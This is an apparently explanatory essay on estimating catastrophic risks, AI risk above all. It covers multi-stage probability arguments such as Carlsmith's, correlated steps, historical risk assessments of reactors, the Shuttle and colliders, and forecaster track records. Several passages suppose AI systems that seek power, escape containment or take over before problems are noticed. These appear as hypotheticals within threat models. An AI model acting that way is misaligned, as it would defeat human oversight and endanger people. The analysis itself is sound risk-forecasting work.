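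Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of stages produces estimates that are too low. People tend to assign moderate probabilities even to stages that are almost certain, so each extra stage lowers the total. A sceptic is also tempted to list more stages. Some stages may be unnecessary. The sixth stage in Silver's forecast was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

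A preference for moderate probabilities can cause a large error when a forecaster multiplies several steps. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of releasing a certain AI model. Someone could divide the release into five steps, such as board approval and completion of the safety tests, each with a 99% chance given the earlier ones. Those numbers multiply to 95%. But a forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for anything, and so gives each step 90%, will get 0.9⁵, or 59%.

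Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the approach "a doomed methodology". Silver's forecast is a single case, and people remember it because it failed. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so his error does not show that multiplying the probabilities of steps usually gives too low a result. Carlsmith also points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others.

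### Steps that share a cause

Yudkowsky's first objection, in the original wording that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, was that the stages depend on one another. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances of passing the later ones should rise too.

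Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.6, which is close to the average of Carlsmith's numbers. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But suppose the forecaster is unsure how hard AI is to control and how well governments would respond. In half of the worlds they consider possible, both are bad and every step has a 0.9 chance. In the other half, every step has a 0.3 chance. The average for each step is still 0.6, but the chance of catastrophe is now

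(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶)/2 = (53.1% + 0.07%)/2 = 27%.

Multiplying the six averages gives an answer nearly six times too low, because each step that happens is evidence that the world is the dangerous kind. The forecaster can avoid the error by asking, before estimating each step, what they would have learned about the world from the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance that the world is dangerous, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
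|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 27% |

For example, if dangerous and safer worlds are equally likely at the start, and each step has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safer one, then the odds after the first step are three to one that the world is dangerous. The chance of the second step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer even though the steps share a cause, as long as each probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps having happened.

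In practice, it is hard to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened vividly enough. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world where companies have released AI systems that seek power, where any earlier warnings did not stop them, and where the damage has passed a trillion dollars. The forecaster then has to consider what the companies and governments in that world must be like. They are probably less competent than the ones the forecaster first had in mind. Carlsmith tried to do this, and says, for instance, that premises 2 and 3 make premise 4 much more likely. But he warns that people may not adjust enough, and nobody can check whether he adjusted enough himself.

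Dependence can also make a later step less likely. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. A trillion-dollar AI disaster might frighten governments into measures they would never have considered before. It would also show that their earlier measures had failed. The 40% he gives to premise 5 has to reflect both effects, and a forecaster who considers only one could set the probability far too high or far too low.

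### Many routes to disaster, many safeguards

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe happens only if six things go wrong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years, argues instead that humanity survives only if many things go right. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

Soares groups his requirements under three headings, and failure to meet any one of the requirements could be enough for disaster. First, there must be some way to use advanced AI that prevents others from destroying the world with it, and a leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out. Second, researchers must learn to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and must do much of this work before they have the most capable systems to study. Third, the organisation must be able to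 tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that AI systems could have several advantages over humans, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for AI to overtake human scientists. This argument is disjunctive, meaning that its conclusion follows if any one of several claims is true, whereas Carlsmith's is conjunctive and needs all of its premises.

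The choice between the two can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose safety depends on four things, each with an independent 0.8 chance of going right. If all four are necessary, the chance of safety is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance of disaster is 59%. Now suppose the four are safeguards, such as careful training, testing before release, monitoring after release and emergency shutdown, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. Disaster then requires all four to fail, which has a chance of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, about 370 times lower than in the first case.

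A shared cause brings the two answers closer together. Suppose each item has a 0.95 chance of going right in competent worlds and a 0.65 chance in incompetent ones, and both kinds of world are equally likely. The average chance for each item is still 0.8.

| | Chance of disaster if the four are independent | Chance of disaster if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Safety needs all four | 59% | 50% |
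| Safety needs any one | 0.16% | 0.75% |

Soares accepts that his requirements share a cause, humanity's competence. He says that adding requirements cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He remains pessimistic partly because he thinks the American government handled Covid-19 badly. He also accepts that some requirements can substitute for others, since very good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination.

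As the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests, a long list of dangers can exaggerate the risk, just as a long list of stages can understate it. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, out of reluctance to go lower, will get 40%.

The main reply to Soares is that many of his requirements may not be necessary. Humanity has survived other dangers without a complete plan by responding to problems as they appeared, and the same might work for AI. That depends largely on how quickly the danger develops. If AI systems improve gradually and early failures are small, people will have several chances to correct mistakes, so the safeguards act as backups for one another. But if a system could take over before anyone noticed a problem, safeguards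 that rely on learning from failures would be of little use, and Soares would be closer to right. His figure of over 90% depends far more on this judgement about speed than on the number of requirements he lists.

A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most capable AI models to governments and other trusted parties, which may make some disasters less likely but could also help a small group to concentrate power. Distributing AI widely has the opposite effects. A forecaster who estimates each danger separately, and assumes each time that governments adopt the best policy against it, may be relying on policies that governments cannot adopt together.

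### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Nobody knows the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises exactly, so some modellers replace each number with a distribution, a weighted range of possible values. In 2023 one group did this in an interactive computer model of his argument. Disagreement among the experts who had reviewed his report guided how wide they made the ranges. As they widened the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers, the median result dropped from 5% to about 0.75%.

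The modellers explain that people cannot make AI safer by becoming less sure about it. The six steps in the earlier example each had a probability of 0.6. If a separate coin toss instead sets each one at 0.9 or 0.3, the median result has three steps of each kind, which gives 0.9³ × 0.3³, or 2.0%. But a few results are much higher, up to 53%, and the mean is still exactly 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

The mean is the right number for most decisions. If a government thinks a risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, it should act as if the risk is 5%. The median also depends on how the modeller frames the problem. If the modeller multiplies the chances that six things go right, wider uncertainty ranges lower the median chance of safety instead, so disaster appears more likely.

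Distributions can change the mean when the uncertain numbers rise and fall together. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y,

where the covariance is positive if high values of x tend to occur with high values of y. This is why the chance of catastrophe was 27% when all six steps depended on the same kind of world and 4.7% when each had its own coin toss. The 2023 model treats its six ranges as independent, although the modellers say that they probably are not. It therefore leaves out the kind of uncertainty that would make the most difference to the answer.

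Distributions also matter when the question is about the low end of the range. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying several very uncertain quantities. The mean may be large because a few combinations of values give millions of civilisations, while many others give none apart from ours. Estimating the chance that we are alone therefore requires the whole distribution, not just the mean.

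### When decomposition helps

Splitting a forecast into steps is most useful when people know more about the steps than about the whole. An economist may have good evidence about whether companies would want to build a certain kind of AI system, and an engineer about whether testing would expose its faults, even if neither has any idea how likely a catastrophe is.

The steps must also be clear enough that two people estimating the same step have the same event in mind. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, where traders need to know exactly what would count as a yes. His trillion-dollar threshold is clearer than the rest, but a catastrophe might happen without passing it. Making a step more precise can exclude cases that matter, so the forecaster needs a separate estimate for the routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out.

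A forecaster who has taken these precautions can still test the result by estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly, and then by estimating the chance that each safeguard works. If multiplying the steps gives 5% and the safeguards imply 40%, at least one estimate is wrong. Averaging the two would hide the mistake, which may be that the forecaster forgot a route to the catastrophe or treated a helpful safeguard as essential.

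Even when nobody trusts the total, the steps can show where people disagree. Someone who accepts four of Carlsmith's numbers but raises premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 90% gets a total of 26% instead of 5%. The two disagree about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether people could contain the ones that do, so they don't need to argue about when advanced AI will arrive or whether companies will want it. Researchers can collect evidence on the difficulty of building such systems by testing existing AI systems, and on containment by studying how governments and companies respond to smaller failures.

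## Allowing for the chance that the risk analysis is wrong

Forecasters can carefully estimate every step on their list and still get the wrong answer because they made a mistake or left something out. For a few once-new technologies, enough time has passed to compare analysts' risk estimates with what happened.

### Reactor accidents

American officials tried for years to put a number on the risk of a reactor accident. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes two attempts from the mid-1960s. One used the little operating data then available and concluded only that a major accident was likely no more than once in 500 years of running a reactor. The other combined judgement, failure data and plant diagrams, and produced estimates of the yearly chance ranging from one in 100 million down to one in 10,000 trillion. Officials found both results useless and did not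 publish them.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was far more thorough. Nearly 60 experts used fault trees to combine the failure rates of individual components. According to the campaign group WISE International, they estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Three years later, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the study's method but not its numbers. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, because the study had errors in both directions. It understated the danger by dealing poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, and overstated it by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The reviewers were certain only that the study had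 understated its margin of error. They also called it "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end.

The electricity industry's research institute was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had probably overestimated the risk, and that any underestimate was by less than a factor of four.

The number of accidents since then depends on what people count. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists eight commercial reactors that had suffered core damage by the end of 2012, including three at Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes experimental reactors but counts Fukushima as one event. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima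 as major accidents.

| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each commercial reactor with core damage (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Each commercial reactor with a large release of radioactivity (Raju) | 5 | 15,247 | 1 in 3,049 |
| Core damage at any civilian reactor, with Fukushima as one (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
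| Major accidents (World Nuclear Association) | 2 | Over 20,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If 1 in 20,000 had been right for every commercial reactor in the world, we would have expected 0.76 core melts by the end of 2012. The chance of six or more separate accidents would have been about 1 in 7,000. The industry's count of two fits the study much better, but it leaves out Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the core certainly melted in 1979.

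However, the study covered only American commercial plants, which account for roughly a quarter of the world's reactor-years. Three Mile Island is the only American accident on Raju's list. If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident at the American plants would have been about 17%. That one accident is therefore weak evidence against the study's figure for American plants, though the worldwide record is strong evidence against applying the figure to reactors everywhere.

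The risk may also have changed. Visualizing Energy reports that the frequency of core damage in American reactors fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. No American reactor on Raju's list had an accident in those years, so the fall must be in calculated risk. Rose and Sweeting (2016), who estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on the list of accidents they used.

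The study was most useful for its ranking of dangers. It found that small coolant leaks and human error accounted for much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that regulators were paying too little attention to this finding. Six months later, equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Fukushima illustrates the weakness the reviewers had identified. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion.

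### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He used simple arithmetic to show that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

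NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. This is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but Feynman reported that estimate after the *Challenger* accident, which may have influenced it. The 110 flights after *Challenger* are a fairer test. If the engineers were right, NASA should have expected to lose about one Shuttle on those flights, and it lost *Columbia* in 2003. If the managers were right that the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing any was about 1 in 900. One accident is too little evidence to tell whether the true risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 300, but it makes the managers' figure very hard to defend, especially since NASA had redesigned the boosters to make the later flights safer.

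*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers' position with that of people who warn about AI. Neither group had many trials to count, and the paper argues that decision makers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but the engineers had better evidence. They had 24 earlier flights and had found damaged seals on boosters recovered from some of them. There is no comparable evidence from a near-miss with an AI catastrophe.

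### Igniting the atmosphere and the Castle Bravo test

Some physicists in the 1940s feared that a nuclear bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and burn the whole atmosphere. For such a fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to produce more energy than it lost. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, compared the two rates and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. Even under these assumptions, the hot electrons would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it.

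Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the first nuclear test would wipe out life on Earth. The Los Alamos physicists still wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Countries have since tested bombs more than a thousand times as powerful in the open air without igniting the atmosphere.

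The same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The usual explanation, which Brookings' *Castle Bravo* repeats in outline, is that the designers underestimated how much their lithium fuel would add to the explosion. In most versions they overlooked reactions in lithium-7, the more common form of the element.

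That explanation appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 contributed only a minor part of the yield, according to modern calculations at Los Alamos. Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in how the designers modelled the bomb's materials under extreme conditions, but say the real cause may never be fully understood.

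The test harmed people mainly because forecasters had not adequately considered radioactive material falling from the top of the mushroom cloud, in the stratosphere. This fallout reached inhabited islands and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) conclude in *Castle Bravo* that it would have contaminated the islands even if the yield had been as predicted. They also found that safety planning had allowed for a large yield. The designers had calculated 15 megatons beforehand as an upper limit, and the head of the scientific group had kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. This margin for error in the yield was wide enough, but it could not make up for a missing source of fallout.

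### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

The failure rate among these cases is an unreliable guide to the chance that a new analysis is wrong, because people remember these cases for a dramatic event or for how spectacular the feared disaster was. Suppose analysts produce 1,000 risk assessments, of which 20 are badly wrong. If 15 of the wrong ones and only 5 of the others become famous, a historian of famous cases will find a failure rate of 75% when the true rate is 2%.

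Many cases are also hard to classify as successes or failures. The Reactor Safety Study gave a doubtful estimate of total risk but a useful ranking of causes, and the Castle Bravo designers' best estimate of the bomb's yield was wrong but their upper limit was adequate. When a feared disaster does not occur, the fear may have been mistaken, or people may have prevented the disaster. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, so the absence of chaos that January does not show that their warnings were wrong.

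When the estimated chance of a disaster is tiny, we learn almost nothing about the estimate's accuracy if no disaster happens. Particle colliders have run for years without destroying the Earth, but we would expect that whether the chance of disaster had been one in a billion or one in a thousand. To measure fairly how often risk analyses are right, we would need a complete set of them, such as every assessment submitted to a regulator in a given year, and scoring rules fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

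### A formula for hidden errors

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The last part of the formula covers the possibility that the argument contains a serious flaw, and so requires a fallback estimate of the danger in that case.

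Suppose a report on a new collider puts the risk of destroying the Earth at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. This is 100 times the report's figure, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's own number smaller would therefore hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same two doubts, the reader's total would still be one in ten million.

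Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. Their example of a faulty theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The physics of his time did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. Their example of a calculation error is the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. For a faulty model they chose Castle Bravo and the lithium-7 explanation, which Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. Their own paper therefore contained an error, though it does not affect the formula.

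"Probing the Improbable" also gives evidence on how common errors are. Journals retract only about 0.006% of biomedical papers, but one study estimated that they would retract 0.1% to 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors, and audits have found mistakes in about 88% of working spreadsheets.

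These rates differ so widely because most errors are harmless. Raju's paper, for example, dates Three Mile Island to 1977 instead of 1979, which doesn't affect his conclusions. In the formula, an argument is unsound only if its error is large enough to matter, and nobody has measured how often that happens in risk assessments. Raju calculates a probability of only 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate of core damage is as low as one in ten million, a figure Indian officials had given for one type of reactor. His general conclusion is convincing, but the chance of a serious flaw in his model must be vastly larger than 4 in a trillion trillion.

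A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not depend on the first. The main safety study of black holes at the LHC made three arguments.

- Several physical theories imply that any black holes would decay almost at once.
- If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have been caught in the Earth.
- If they were stable and neutral, and could destroy the Earth quickly, similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

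If three arguments each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But if all three relied on an assumption with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false, the chance that all three were flawed would be at least one in ten thousand. As with the backup generators at Fukushima, the number of arguments matters less than whether they could all fail for the same reason.

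### Where the fallback number comes from

The fallback is the probability the reader would give to disaster after learning that the argument had failed, using everything else they know. One way to estimate it is from a base rate. If physicists had carried out 10,000 novel experiments without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule would give a probability of about one in 10,000 that the next would cause one. This estimate is subject to the usual doubts about which experiments to count.

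The total depends heavily on the choice of fallback. In the collider example, a fallback of 1% would raise the total to about one in 100,000, while a fallback of one in a million would lower it to about one in 500 million. Ord and colleagues consider the fallback, P(X|not A), the hardest part of the formula to estimate. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was one in ten thousand, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%. They thought an estimate that low would be overconfident without a substantial argument.

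This asks too much of the physicists. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the experiment dangerous, and for a black hole to destroy the Earth, several unlikely things would still have to be true. The history of an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, supports this. An influential study put the risk of its producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. After the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument had overlooked the problem of records that only survivors can read. Their corrected limit was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. (If Thomas is right about such records, the flaw was less serious than it seemed.)

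A fallback estimate can itself rest on a flawed argument, so allowing for error has no natural end. In practice, a forecaster can try the highest and lowest fallbacks they consider reasonable and see whether the decision changes. Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it is safe. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel.

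### Applying the formula to AI forecasts

The formula raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Imagine an argument that advanced AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, with a 95% probability if the argument is sound. A reader might be 75% sure of its theory, that capable AI agents tend to seek power, and 80% sure that its model of AI development is adequate if the theory is right. The arithmetic is trivial, so the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. If the reader would otherwise put the risk at 10%, the total is

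(0.95 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.57 + 0.04 = 61%.

Here, the fallback matters less than the reader's confidence in the argument. Lowering the fallback from 10% to 1% only reduces the total to 57%, but lowering the chance that the argument is sound from 60% to 30% reduces it to 36%. People who disagree about a confident forecast of doom should therefore spend most of their time on whether the argument is sound.

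A small chance that an argument for safety is wrong can greatly increase a low risk estimate. If the median sceptic's 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study came from an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and the estimate would be 5% if it were flawed, the total would be 0.6%, five times as high. That would raise the risk above the 0.2% threshold in the earlier example of a $1 trillion restriction on AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imagined disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. It replies that this is not relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Even the sceptics' figure is enormous by the standards of collider physics.

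The formula applies to the output of an argument, not to a considered opinion. A sceptic who says 0.12% may have already allowed for being wrong, and making that allowance twice would push the estimate too far towards the fallback. Carlsmith's 5%, by contrast, is the product of the probabilities he assigns to his six premises. Anyone applying the formula to it first needs to decide whether "not A" includes catastrophes that bypass those premises.

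### Whether short arguments are safer

Each extra step in an analysis is another chance to make a mistake. Ord and colleagues note that the influential study of the New York collider needed around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk the study was meant to rule out.

But a short argument can depend on a mistaken assumption that it never states. In 1966, according to a history that Raju cites, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year. It reasoned that each of three main subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied the three probabilities. This ignored events that disable all three subsystems. Raju's worldwide count of core damage implies a rate about 500 times as high. On the same count, the much more elaborate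 Reactor Safety Study was wrong by a factor of about 10. The simplest estimate, the limit of one accident in 500 years from early operating data, has held up, but it was too loose to be very useful.

Short arguments have a clearer advantage when people check them. Suppose a short argument and a long one each have a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and reviewers would find 90% of such flaws in the short one but only 40% in the long one. If both pass review, the chance of a remaining flaw is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%, for the short argument and 0.12/0.92, or 13%, for the long one. Passing review is therefore better evidence that the short argument is sound. A short argument lacks this advantage if nobody has tried to refute it or if critics have examined only its stated steps.

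The builders of a long analysis can make it easier to check by publishing each calculation clearly and inviting a second team to look for flaws. They can also include predictions about small, common accidents, which reviewers can compare with experience long before any large accident happens. Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees more widely, but only where there are adequate data or where experts know enough to supply credible probabilities.

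The argument about the atmosphere was convincing for a different reason. The physicists exaggerated the danger at each uncertain point, so they could be wrong about the details and still be right that the air would not burn. A forecast that multiplies best guesses has no such margin, whether it uses three guesses or 300. For advanced AI, it is hard to find even one assumption that everyone would agree is worse than reality and that would still leave humanity safe.

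## Using forecasters' track records

A reader who cannot find a flaw in a forecast can still check how often the forecaster has been right. Psychologists have scored experts on political and economic questions since the 1980s, and more recently have scored some of the people who also estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. It is harder to judge how well a record on questions that resolve within a few years predicts accuracy on a question that resolves in 2100.

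### Foxes and hedgehogs

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces Tetlock's research to the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. Tetlock wondered what "expert" meant if they could differ so much. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, collected more than 80,000 probabilities from them over about two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

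A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a country's economic growth might stay about the same, rise or fall. The expert divided 100% probability among the three. Tetlock then checked whether events that experts gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and whether experts gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not.

He compared the experts' forecasts with several alternatives. One gave each answer an equal chance. Others used base rates, or simple extrapolation rules that predicted more of whatever had been happening. The experts did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but on average only about as well as giving each answer an equal chance. They did not clearly beat the extrapolation rules on any subject, and statistical models fitted to the past data did better still. About 15% of the events that experts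 called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. People forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than well-informed outsiders.

Some experts did better than others, and their style of thinking mattered more than their politics or qualifications, which made little difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, two types he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they knew the most facts they could fit to their theory.

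Tetlock rescored the forecasts with heavier penalties for missing a change than for wrongly predicting one, because hedgehogs might argue that false alarms are worth making if they help to catch rare upheavals. The foxes still scored better than the hedgehogs, but by a smaller margin.

These results do not show that simple arguments are better or worse in general. The extrapolation rule, which is simple in having few adjustable numbers, did well, while the hedgehog's theory, which is simple in having few premises, did badly. The results also don't support adding detail, since Tetlock's scenario exercises misled the foxes most. For AI, they should make us wary of anyone who derives a confident forecast from one principle, such as "the more intelligent species always wins" or "people always adapt to new technology".

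The study provides less evidence about forecasts for the end of the century. Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether a particular president would leave office by a given date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so it could measure what improved their forecasts.

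Less than an hour of training in using base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with those of untrained volunteers, according to a 2016 analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues. Teamwork helped more. Tetlock and Gardner report that people who could discuss the questions in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams of their own. About 70% of these superforecasters kept their status the following year, so luck cannot explain most of their success.

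Averaging forecasts also made them more accurate, partly for a mathematical reason. If several people give probabilities p for an event, m is the average of those probabilities, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

average of (p − x)² = (m − x)² + average of (p − m)².

The left side is the forecasters' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the score of their average forecast. The last term measures how much they disagree. It is never negative, so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Suppose three people give 20%, 50% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. But if all three forecasts are too low for the same reason, averaging them does not correct the mistake.

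The Good Judgment Project went further and pushed its averages towards 0% or 100%. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays cautious, but someone who had all of it could be more confident. One way to make this adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. The adjustment worked on questions about elections and treaties, where the project could tune it against hundreds of outcomes. But squaring the odds also cuts a 2% risk of catastrophe about fiftyfold, to 0.04%, and there are no outcomes to show whether that is an improvement.

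### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a new kind of tournament that would still score short-range accuracy but also ask about dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or general existential risk. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

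The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

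The two groups differed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from differing general views of how fragile civilisation is, not from anything specific to AI.

The specialists were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement also noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The people who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

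How the organisers asked about small probabilities may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. Replying to the comments, an employee of the institute said that specialists and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, because the specialists already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would considerably change the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

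Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and done so more freely when their forecasts would not soon be tested. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimate is an error, but the extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would give the same pattern of answers.

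Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have understood the arguments better, but predicting a group's opinion is a different skill from predicting the world. A person who sees a danger that the group has missed will not predict the group's answers well unless they know that the group has missed it.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

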